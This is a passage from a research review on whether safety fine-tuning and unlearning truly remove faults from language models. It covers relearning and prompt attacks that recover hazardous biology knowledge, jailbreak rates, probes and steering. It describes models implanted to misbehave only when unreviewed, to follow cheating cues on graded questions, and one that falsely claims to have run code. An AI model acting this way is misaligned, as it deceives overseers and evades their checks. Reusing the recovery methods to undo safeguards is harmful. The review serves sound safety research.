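Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 5% and a later word has a probability of 95%, the push on the first word is 19 times as strong. In two Llama models, Lyu and colleagues found that next-token probabilities rose sharply after the first few words and then leveled off near 50%, for both refusals and harmful answers. The later words of real answers therefore still receive some training.

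Filtered self-training can have a similar weakness. Suppose the filter rejects every answer that opens with flattery. The kept data contain no flattering openings, so the model gets no training in recovering from one. If a user gets the model to open with flattery, it may continue the answer as it would have before training.

The earlier example was more favorable, because 14% of the answers that began "What a fantastic idea" became frank enough to pass. Training on those answers makes the model more likely to recover after a flattering opening. A filter that judges the whole answer could therefore give more lasting protection than one that rejects every answer with a flattering opening, even if both reduce flattery equally on ordinary prompts.

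Shallow alignment isn't inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation before deciding, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. Gautam and colleagues used BCT on examples with forced openings, which had raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 44 percentage points in two models. The training eliminated the increase.

Training that corrects one weakness can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm after repeated rejection, the success rate of jailbreaks on a set of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%.

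*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm grow stronger as it continues a harmful answer. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer makes the model more likely to refuse. Shallow training may therefore leave a model able to detect that its answer is harmful but not able to stop reliably.

### Recovering knowledge after unlearning

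Changed prompts can also recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with questions reworded, translated or padded with irrelevant text. Before unlearning, the model Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU or ELM, it answered about 30% correctly, while guessing would give 25%.

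One kind of changed prompt raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, restoring about three quarters of what it had lost. Accuracy did not recover comparably with any of the other methods. But four of those methods had also lowered the models' general knowledge scores, so the changed prompts may have had less effect partly because those models had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the requested format, and about 40% of those were correct. Its low overall score therefore came partly from its failure to use that format, not just from missing knowledge.

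### What a recovery proves and what a failed attempt leaves open

Suppose the flattering assistant, after treatment, flatters 2% of users who show it a flawed business plan, but 30% when the user sounds anxious. If a clean control also flatters 30% of anxious users, the prompt explains the rise. If the control flatters only 8% of them, the other 22 percentage points come from a difference in the two models' training.

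Dubiński and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class with models trained on secure code. Given a classroom-style prompt, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The models trained on secure code gave almost none under the same prompt, which is strong evidence that the insecure code caused the difference.

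A difference of this kind rules out removal, but it doesn't measure how much of the fault is left. Triggered rates of 0.41% and 25% would both rule out removal, but their practical consequences are very different. The treatment can also create a new trigger. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt produced the persona nearly every time, far more often than it did in models that had never been inoculated.

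Testers should also search for prompts that make the control misbehave, as thoroughly as they do for the treated model. If they try thousands of prompts on the treated model and then run only the most successful ones on the control, the treated model will tend to look worse by chance.

When testers fail to find a behavior, their result covers only the prompts they tried and the number of answers they sampled. Sampling more answers doesn't help if none of the prompts contains the trigger, and triggers can be hard to guess, as the experiments with harmless and opposite prompts show. Mai and Kaczér therefore warn that finding no misalignment with their cues doesn't show that no trigger exists.

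*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that it is still unsettled whether emergent misalignment is removed or only suppressed. It cites a replication study in which stopping the harmful training early seemed to remove the misalignment from one model but only suppress it in another.

Even a model that resists every changed prompt may relearn the behavior faster than a model that never learned it. RMU held up well against the prompts that Jang and colleagues tried, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found that small models treated with RMU quickly regained the unwanted ability when fine-tuned on it.

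## What internal activity shows after the behavior has stopped

A treated model can pass every changed prompt and still process text differently from a clean control. Studies from 2025 and 2026 often find traces of a behavior or a piece of knowledge in a model's activations after it has disappeared from the model's answers, though a trace doesn't always mean that the behavior can return. None of these studies examined a model trained on its own filtered outputs to remove a behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about filtered self-training.

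### How probes and steering work

At each layer, the activation for a token is a list of a few thousand numbers, which we can write as a vector h. To build a linear probe for flattery, a researcher records h just before the assistant answers each of 500 prompts and labels it by whether the answer turned out to be flattering. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that

P(flattery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

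matches the labels as closely as possible, and checks the result on new prompts.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. If m₁ is the average activation before flattering answers and m₀ the average before frank ones, the direction is

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖.

The projection v · h measures how far a new activation h lies along the direction v. Researchers can also compare two models on the same prompts, so that v points from one model's average activation to the other's.

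A probe or a direction shows only that some information is present. Steering tests whether the direction affects behavior. It replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer while the model writes, where α sets the strength of the push. If the assistant then flatters more, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, pushing along v is enough to produce flattery. Ablation replaces h with h − (v · h)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v. If the flattery stops and the assistant otherwise works normally, the model was relying on v. The two tests can give different results, because pushing along v can produce flattery in a model whose own flattery doesn't depend on v.

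### An owl preference passed through ten generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares answers and activations on the same prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short answers that all named owls. The resulting model, the first teacher, continued 30,000 lists of random numbers, and a filter kept only the continuations made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those continuations, and it became the teacher for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such chains.

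They tested each generation on 20 questions that ask it to choose an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. The table combines results from the three chains. The last column gives the probe's score at one layer as a share of the first teacher's score.

| Generation | Owl mentions, default system prompt | Owl mentions, empty system prompt | Probe score, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
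| Teacher | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% | 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0% | 57.5% |

The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The students trained and wrote their numbers under Qwen's default system prompt. Without that prompt, they almost never mentioned owls, even in the first generation. The number training therefore seems to have tied the preference for owls to the default prompt from the start, as happened with the Qwen model with a preference for wolves described earlier.

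To build the probe, Vo and colleagues first measured how the owl training had moved each teacher r away from the original Qwen, averaged over 20 separate prompts q:

d_r = mean over q of [h(teacher r, q) − h(original, q)].

They scored each chain along a leave-one-out direction, built only from the other two chains' teachers, s and t:

v = (d_s + d_t) / ‖d_s + d_t‖.

A student's score on a prompt q is v · [h(student, q) − h(original, q)], which is how far the student has moved along that direction. Leaving out the chain's own teacher means a high score can't come from quirks of that teacher's training run, but it can still come from anything the three teachers share besides owls, such as the chatty style of their training answers.

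With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their scores were positive on all 20 prompts in all three chains. The scores were about 30% as high as with the default prompt. The researchers also ran a control chain for two generations, following the same steps but without the owl training, and its scores were close to zero. Because this control never had the preference, the difference counts against removal in the comparative sense.

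A positive score alone doesn't prove that a model has the preference. In a fourth chain, the teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter and the preference disappeared. Under the default prompt, the students in this chain still scored 15% to 18% as high as their teacher. The researchers also built a direction from the difference between two sets of dolphin prompts, and the owl students scored about as high on it as on a direction contrasting owls with dolphins.

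Steering separated these cases better. Vo and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original Qwen, then added it to the original's activations. At the strongest setting they reported for the three chains, the original mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with an empty one. Directions from the control and failed chains produced no owls at that strength, and the dolphin direction produced almost none.

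So a student that never mentions owls under an empty prompt differs from the original in a way that can make the original mention them under that prompt. But the researchers measured the difference under the default prompt, where the student still talks about owls. The push was also roughly seven times as large, relative to the usual size of the activations, as the shift measured with the probe in the students under an empty prompt. At half the strength, owls appeared in about 6% of answers with an empty prompt. The result shows that the students' weights still carried the preference, but not that the small shift under an empty prompt could make a model mention owls.

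The study covers one harmless preference in one model. Two of the three chains used teachers that Vo and colleagues picked because most of their outputs passed the filter. Across eight teachers that all named owls every time, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so a chain with a randomly chosen teacher might lose the preference much sooner. The researchers trained the students through rank-16 adapters on only part of the network. When they gave the teachers larger adapters, the teachers wrote about owls in most of their number answers, few answers passed the filter, and the first students mentioned owls at most 1.7% of the time.

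Each generation also started from a fresh copy of Qwen, so anything that survived had to be learned from the numbers. This is more like restarting from an earlier checkpoint than ordinary filtered self-training, where the faulty weights carry over from round to round. Even so, the decay was slow. If the trend continued, the probe's score would fall by only about 7% each time the number of generations doubled.

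### What unlearned models still contain

Unlearning research provides more probe results, but the training data or target outputs in these studies came from outside the treated model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for traces of memorized text in Pythia-70M, a small open model that can recite the opening of a common software license almost word for word. They paired such texts with paraphrases that the model hadn't memorized and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They then tested the probe on a pair it had never seen, so that it couldn't succeed by recognizing particular words.

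Their cleanest test used a much smaller network they had trained to recite nine secret sentences. They then trained it to match the outputs of a teacher that had never seen the secrets. The student's probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.0026%, and it predicted other text almost as well as the teacher. The probe still scored 92.2% on the student, compared with 66.1% on the teacher at its best layer. This fits the earlier experiment with Korean, where matching outputs also hid a difference in the weights. Directly editing the weights that stored the secrets also stopped the recitation, but the probe still scored 100%.

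The results on Pythia-70M itself are weaker. The probe scored 92.9% before unlearning and between 85.7% and 92.9% after four published methods, including one that had severely damaged the model's general ability. But the probe had only a few texts to classify. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, the top 5% of shuffles also reached about 92.9%. One of the four methods, RMU, had barely reduced the recitation.

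Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how an output can hide what an activation contains. The last step of a language model multiplies the activation h by a matrix W to give every token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose there is a direction v for which Wv = λ(1, 1, …, 1). Adding cv to the activation then raises every token's score by the same amount, cλ, and the probability of token i is

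exp(s_i + cλ) / Σ exp(s_j + cλ) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).

The shift cancels, so c could encode a forbidden fact without changing the output. This proves that such hiding is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning leaves facts in such directions.

Researchers trained a new output layer on the activations at each layer of an unlearned model, using the answers to 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested it on the other 20%. In one example, the unlearned model gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's party, while the new output layer, reading from a few layers earlier, gave the correct year, 2005. On invented author biographies, news articles and dangerous biology, the new output layers often recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own answers did.

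Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues used a different method that needs no trained probe. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), they ran each question through a model twice, once with the real name and once with a substitute, and subtracted the activations. They reasoned that if the model knows the subject, the differences should point in similar directions across questions. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and in varied directions for invented authors. Some of this gap may come from the questions, since those about Harry Potter share one fictional world and a small cast of names.

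They then applied five unlearning methods to three models. After one of the methods, Llama-3-8B no longer reproduced any of the forgotten answers, but the pattern in its activations had hardly changed. RMU, which acts on activations directly, changed the pattern more but didn't erase it.

The pattern of activations did not consistently predict whether the knowledge could be recovered. Across about 45 runs, more scattered activations correlated with less recovery when the attack put examples in the prompt (−0.51). For attacks that steered the activations or searched for an adversarial string of tokens, related measures of scatter correlated with more recovery (0.48 and 0.45). Peleg and colleagues found no reliable link for a fourth attack, which tries to detect whether a text was in the training data. An auditor who saw only the activations would therefore need to know the attack before treating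 scatter as a sign that the knowledge is hard to recover.

### When a probe finds little

How much a probe recovers from a model treated with RMU can depend on the kind of probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which linear probes recovered little from such a model at any layer, and the model scored close to chance on multiple-choice biology questions. Models treated with two other methods scored above 41%. But when the researchers trained new output layers to write full answers, the RMU model leaked more than those models did.

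Rupa and Andy got low probe accuracy by training against the probe itself. Their method repeatedly refits a probe and then changes the model so that memorized and paraphrased texts look the same along the probe's direction. In one version for Pythia-70M, a new linear probe's accuracy fell to 54.8% at a middle layer, no better than guessing. The best of several nonlinear classifiers still reached 78.9% there, and the linear probe reached 92.9% at the last layer. On Mistral-7B, which is about a hundred times larger, accuracy fell to between 50% and 71.4% at the five layers they targeted but stayed at 88.1% at another.

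These low readings are poor evidence of removal, because the training optimized for them. The same problem would arise if a developer added a flattery probe to the filter in filtered self-training. The filter would then favor answers that the probe misses, so the probe would no longer be an independent test.

### Features linked to emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested knowledge this way more than dispositions. The best-known work on dispositions is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. It compares GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

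One feature that rose sharply, which the researchers named the toxic persona feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. How much the feature increased also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

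The feature sometimes became more active before the behavior appeared. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% on the misalignment test, though the feature was more active. If the same holds for filtered data, a filter that lets a few percent of bad answers through could leave an internal change that ordinary tests miss.

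Wang and colleagues also tried corrective training on correct answers written by GPT-4o, a clean version of the same model. After 35 steps with four examples each, training on secure code had cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice had cut them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on correct health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different field may mainly suppress the broader misalignment.

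These recovery figures come from the models' answers, so we can't tell from them whether the toxic persona feature fell back to its level in the original GPT-4o or stayed high while something else counteracted it. Both are plausible, since answers and activations moved in opposite directions in the earlier sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) shows that outweighing a behavior can suppress it. The researchers took models trained on bad medical advice and, without changing their weights, added a feature that this training had weakened. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

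| Model | Feature added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Claims to be an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

The changes from the bad training were all still in the weights, so this could only be suppression. If corrective training strengthened the same features, the answers could look just as good. The study also found that the features that were best at causing misalignment in a clean model weren't always the ones whose subtraction corrected a misaligned model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest of these features didn't correct the misalignment. An auditor who looks for the responsible feature by steering a clean model can therefore pick the wrong one.

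Where to look inside a model may also depend on how it was trained. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt deleted a persona direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction left them at 4.4%. But as the adapter's rank rose, the change in activations lined up less with the persona direction, and when they trained all the weights, the change pointed the opposite way. Most model organisms are trained with low-rank adapters, so a probe developed on them might miss the same fault in a model trained on all its weights.

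Pushing the model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning was meant to reduce misalignment but raised it from about 24% to about 51%. A push of the same size in a random direction lowered misalignment. The weights may have adapted to counteract the push away from the persona direction.

*An Emergent Mirage*, however, reports only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and suggests that some of the reported changes reflect quirks of the data and the tests. The strong result on GPT-4o may not carry over to other models.

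### An attempt to audit a conditionally misaligned model

In another 2026 course project, a researcher tried to find conditional misalignment in a model's activations while its answers looked normal. The researcher had created the model by accident while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 benign conversations as a control. The software had inserted Qwen's default system prompt into every example. The model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time when the prompt included the sentence identifying it as Qwen and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case. Two more training runs had similar results.

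The audit used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. A judge scored the descriptions on five traits, including harmfulness and risk tolerance, without knowing which model they came from. Without the identifying sentence, the fine-tuned model's descriptions were indistinguishable from the original's on all five traits. Adding the sentence made them more person-like but no more harmful.

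The random sample had contained almost no misaligned answers, so the researcher ran a second comparison, this time between misaligned and aligned answers that the fine-tuned model gave with the sentence present. When one answer of each kind was compared, the scores for harm, risk and ignoring constraints correctly identified the misaligned one 81% to 84% of the time. But these activations came from eight tokens into the answer, when the model might already have written some misaligned text, so the scores could simply reflect that text. The audit therefore found signs of misbehavior in progress, but no signs of a dormant tendency that the trigger would activate.

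### Controls for misleading readings

A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Rupa and Andy deleted their probe's direction from Pythia-70M at the layer where the probe worked best. The probe's advantage at that layer, compared with telling two paraphrases apart, fell from 64 to 16 percentage points, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before, so the direction marked memorized text but wasn't needed to produce it. A probe that still works after treatment is therefore weak evidence that the behavior can return. Ablating the direction in the faulty model, before treatment, shows whether the behavior ever depended on it. Steering the treated model along the direction then shows whether it can still produce the behavior, provided that the same steering has less effect on a clean control.

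A probe can also learn the answer during its own training. The new output layers that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained on 80% of the questions have millions of adjustable weights. They could learn that many answers are years around 2005, or link an author's name in one question to facts in another. Splitting the data by author or article, so that no subject appears in both the training and test questions, would prevent some of this. A stronger check is to train the same probe on a model that was never trained on the material. For the invented authors, this could be the model before it was trained on their biographies.

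Rupa and Andy's checks show how much such a comparison can matter. Even on a held-out pair, their probe had an average advantage of 18.8 percentage points in a Pythia-70M with random weights, compared with 32.3 points in the trained model. More than half of the apparent trace could therefore come from the texts and the network's design, although in the random network the advantage was strongest at the first layer and gone by the last.

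A test can also miss a trace that is there. Suppose two numbers in the activation, a and b, are each 1 or −1 at random, and the assistant goes on to flatter when they match and answer frankly when they don't. Each number averages zero before both kinds of answer, so the difference of means is zero. No linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly, but a small network that computes the product ab can. Testing several kinds of classifier at every layer and at several positions in the text reduces the risk of missing such a trace, as long as the same search is run on the clean control.

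A probe can have low accuracy even when its answers separate the two classes perfectly. After one version of Rupa and Andy's treatment, the probe's accuracy on held-out texts was 0%, so reversing its answers would have made every one correct. They therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. Because this raises the score expected from guessing, they compare their results with those from shuffled labels instead of with 50%.

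Dispositions are also difficult to probe for once training has stopped the visible behavior. A probe for flattery needs examples of the assistant about to flatter, and the trained assistant may no longer produce any. Researchers can instead take the direction from the version that still flatters, as Vo and colleagues took theirs from the teachers, but further training may have moved the trace of the disposition to a different direction. If nobody knew about the fault before the behavior stopped, researchers have no examples of it from which to build a direction.

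## How quickly the behavior returns under further fine-tuning

A relearning test also needs examples of the behavior to retrain the treated model, but another model or a person can write these flattering answers. Most published tests show which treatments last longest, but few include a control that could show whether a treatment removed anything.

### Data, length and control

Retraining a model on the original bad examples shows how easily someone could bring a fault back on purpose. To test whether the fault could come back by accident when another team adapts the model, researchers can retrain it on unrelated material, such as solved math problems. If the fault returns after unrelated training, that is stronger evidence that some of it remained, because the new data contains nothing that could teach it.

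Measuring only at the end of fine-tuning can miss a difference in how quickly the behavior returns. Ten flattering training examples may change neither the treated assistant nor the control, while 10,000 may make both flatter constantly. The learning rate also matters. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much knowledge as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Slow relearning at one setting is therefore weak evidence that the behavior was removed.

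They also point out that a count of training steps means little without a baseline, which is the problem that a clean control solves.

Models can also start with different rates of the behavior. If one assistant's flattery rate rises from 1% to 21% and another's from 15% to 25%, the first has the larger rise, but the second still flatters more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving many versions of each treated model and comparing only those with nearly the same starting accuracy.

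A badly damaged model can look resistant to relearning because it can no longer learn much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 points after unlearning with a variant of RMU, while models whose general behavior had collapsed recovered little. Teaching the treated model and the control a harmless new behavior would show whether they still learn at similar speeds.

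### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If researchers retrain a model on a fact it has unlearned, such as the World Health Organization's founding in 1948, and it then answers correctly, it may have recovered the old knowledge or learned the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoided this ambiguity by splitting the unlearned facts into two groups, T and V, then retraining the model on T and testing it on V. They chose facts that give almost no information about each other. For example, learning when a war ended shouldn't reveal when an organization was founded. If retraining on T raises accuracy on V, the model must still have contained the facts in V.

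Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the true answer to a question and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had started in 1949, in other words, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this for a real network, so they used accuracy on V as a stand-in.

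They treated Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers. They then retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. To measure how much came back, they calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge was still in the model.

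The fourth set of facts paired random names with random birth years, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a rate that low may mean the model recovered almost none of the facts.

An error initially hid this result. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the original list contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining appeared to recover the forgotten dates. A reviewer's comment led to the error's discovery, and the recovery disappeared with the corrected list. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one such set. If they are right, this is one reason treatments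 would look more thorough on implanted faults than on natural ones.

The method can miss knowledge if a model hides each fact separately, since unlocking T might then leave V hidden. To check this, the researchers built a model that certainly still contained the knowledge. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test therefore worked even when the model hid only some facts, although naturally hidden facts may behave differently.

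Unlearned knowledge can also return after training on harmless text. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, retrained unlearned models on 1,000 general instructions and recovered some facts about celebrities. They attribute this to a form of shallow alignment, in which some neurons suppress the answer while the neurons encoding it remain. Much of the recovery was modest. In Llama 3.2, accuracy on questions about the unlearned facts rose from zero to between 13% and 33%. The benchmark's stopping rule suggests that guessing would score about 33%, so some of these models may only have stopped avoiding the right answer.

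Splitting the examples doesn't work as well for a disposition. An assistant that learns to flatter users about business plans may start flattering them about poems even if it never did so before. Flattery on held-out topics could therefore come from ordinary generalization, and measuring how much of it does requires a clean control that goes through the same retraining.

### Image models compared with a retrained control

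Such a control is practical for small image generators. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made one generator forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. For each, they trained a control from scratch without the unwanted images. They then trained every model for 50 steps on 20 of those images and measured how much the share of unwanted images in its output changed, relative to the control.

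The methods that left image quality intact seemed to succeed on one dataset and fail on the other. For the digit, they scored between 0.26 and 0.29, meaning the treated models regained it much more slowly than the control learned it. For male faces, they scored between 1.33 and 1.53, meaning the treated models relearned them faster than the control learned them.

Each score comes from one run with 128 generated images. The face results all share a single control, so an unusually slow control would have inflated them all. The most resistant model scored zero, but gradient ascent had damaged it so badly that its images were unrecognizable.

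Mandal and Gottwald take the slow return of the digit as a sign of successful unlearning. But a model just like the control would relearn at the control's speed. A score near 0.27 suggests the treatment made the digit harder to learn, which may be useful but isn't the same as restoring the state of a model that never saw it.

### Training only part of the network

When any model would pick up a behavior quickly, the treated model can't learn it much faster than the control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to widen this gap by fine-tuning only a random fraction of the adjustable weights, usually between 3% and 25%. No model learns the behavior if too few weights are trained, and every model learns it if all of them are. In between, models that already contain the behavior tend to learn it much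 better than those that don't. A plausible reason is that training a few weights is enough to strengthen something already in the network but not to build it from scratch.

Researchers first trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One overlooked flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these models from their controls. The researchers then trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples of each behavior without the trigger. Afterward, all five models showed their hidden behavior more strongly than their controls did.

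The controls in that experiment had been trained on good behavior under the same system prompts, which may have made them more resistant and accounted for part of the gap. A second experiment used the untouched Qwen3-14B as the control, and the method still separated it from seven models with implanted behaviors. The training examples in the second experiment were related to each behavior but didn't demonstrate it. For a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the examples were arguments for deploying powerful models quickly.

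The method also detected a fault that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but only on unusual prompts. Training 5% of the trainable weights in its adapter brought this behavior to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. Lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive prompt search had not found in the model, stayed at zero.

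All the models with hidden faults in this study still misbehaved in some situations. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a fault, and it's unknown whether the method can find what remains after filtered self-training.

### Cue-following after four treatments

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran relearning tests on two implanted faults. To create the first, they trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which carried a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a line of grading code or a professor's supposed opinion. The training answers refer to the cue partway through their reasoning and then follow it.

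They measured cheating only on questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and counted how often the cue made it switch to the planted wrong answer. The original GPT-OSS-20B switched 26.1% of the time and the faulty version 70.3%. They then treated the faulty version with 1,000 new questions that also carried misleading cues.

The methods differ in where the training text comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on GPT-5 reasoning that ignored the cue and reached the correct answer. In GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a program rewarded correct ones and penalized planted ones. PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a version of GRPO in which some answers start from a bad beginning. Prefix-SFT uses the same bad beginnings but takes the rest of the answer from a source other than the model.

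The table shows how often the treated GPT-OSS-20B models cheated. The third and fourth columns show the rate after retraining on the original bad examples, and the last column shows it after separate training on 6,000 unrelated math and programming solutions.

| Treatment | Right after treatment | 500 bad examples | 2,000 bad examples | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
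| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The effect of GRPO, which trains the model on its own scored answers, lasted no longer here than that of supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. PEARL held up better, but the rate of the behavior still rose about tenfold.

The figures don't show whether any of the treatments left the fault in place, because the test doesn't include the original model retrained on the same bad examples. That model already followed the cue 26.1% of the time before any bad training, so it might well have passed 35.5% after 2,000 examples. The closest substitute is the training that created the faulty model, which raised the original model's rate to 70.3%. But that training took three passes through the data and nearly 190 weight updates, compared with about 16 for 2,000 examples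 in the relearning test.

The missing control also affects how the last column can be interpreted. Training on unrelated data roughly doubled the cheating rate under all three treatments, yet every rate stayed well below the original model's. The treatments had taught the models to ignore cues more than they had at any earlier point, and the unrelated data may have partly undone that change without bringing back the implanted fault. In the earlier technical report on the same kind of cheating, harmless retraining usually didn't bring it back either.

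On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning's effect lasted longer than PEARL's. Right after treatment, the cheating rate was 3.9% with supervised fine-tuning and 1.6% with PEARL. After further training on 500 bad examples, both rates were about 7.5%, and after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues credit the supervised training data, which showed the model exactly how to respond to each kind of cue. How long a method's effect lasts therefore seems to depend on the model and the fault, and the method with the lowest rate right after treatment doesn't always last longest.

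GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, which still cheated 74.8% of the time and answered only 25.1% of ordinary questions correctly. With one pass of supervised fine-tuning beforehand, cheating fell to 1.3%, because the model then produced enough honest answers for the rewards to differ between answers. For a model that cheats nearly every time, a little outside text can make training on its own answers work.

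### Why PEARL starts from bad beginnings

Once a treatment starts to work, nearly all of the model's answers are good, and it learns little from further GRPO training. Suppose the model cheats on 1% of its answers and writes four per question. For about 96% of questions, all four answers are honest and get equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. It also gets almost no practice at recovering after it starts to go wrong.

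PEARL trains the model to recover from faulty beginnings. Before training, it samples 50 answers per question from the faulty model and stores those that show the fault. During training, it cuts stored answers at random points and has the model continue from there. If half of the continuations recover, a group of four gets identical rewards only about 12% of the time, so most groups provide a training signal. The rewards and weight updates apply only to the words the model adds, so it never learns to write the faulty beginning itself.

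He and colleagues argue that retraining on bad data pushes a model into these half-finished bad answers. A model that can recover from them should need more retraining before its final answers turn bad. Training the flattering assistant to recover would mean starting some of its answers with "What a fantastic idea" and rewarding those that go on to point out the flaw.

Prefix-SFT suggests that training on bad beginnings isn't enough by itself to slow relearning. Its models saw beginnings similar to PEARL's but learned a fixed correction followed by text from outside the model, and they relearned cheating about as fast as models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. PEARL's advantage could come from the model writing its own recovery, or from the penalty on continuations that fail. Training a model only on its own successful recoveries from bad beginnings would separate the two explanations,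 because failed continuations would be discarded rather than penalized.

### Retraining on insecure code

The second fault was emergent misalignment. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. No cue triggers it, so they used general safety data, consisting of 500 questions with answers by Claude Opus 4.6. In their main stage, GRPO and PEARL used only the questions and trained the model on its own answers, which GPT-4o-mini scored. In the runs below, both methods began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on Claude's answers.

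These results appear to include the control that was missing earlier. One row starts at 1.5% misaligned answers, far below the faulty model's rate, so it is almost certainly the original GPT-OSS-20B. The columns show the number of insecure-code examples used in retraining, with examples repeating after the first 6,000.

| Model | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
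| Faulty, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
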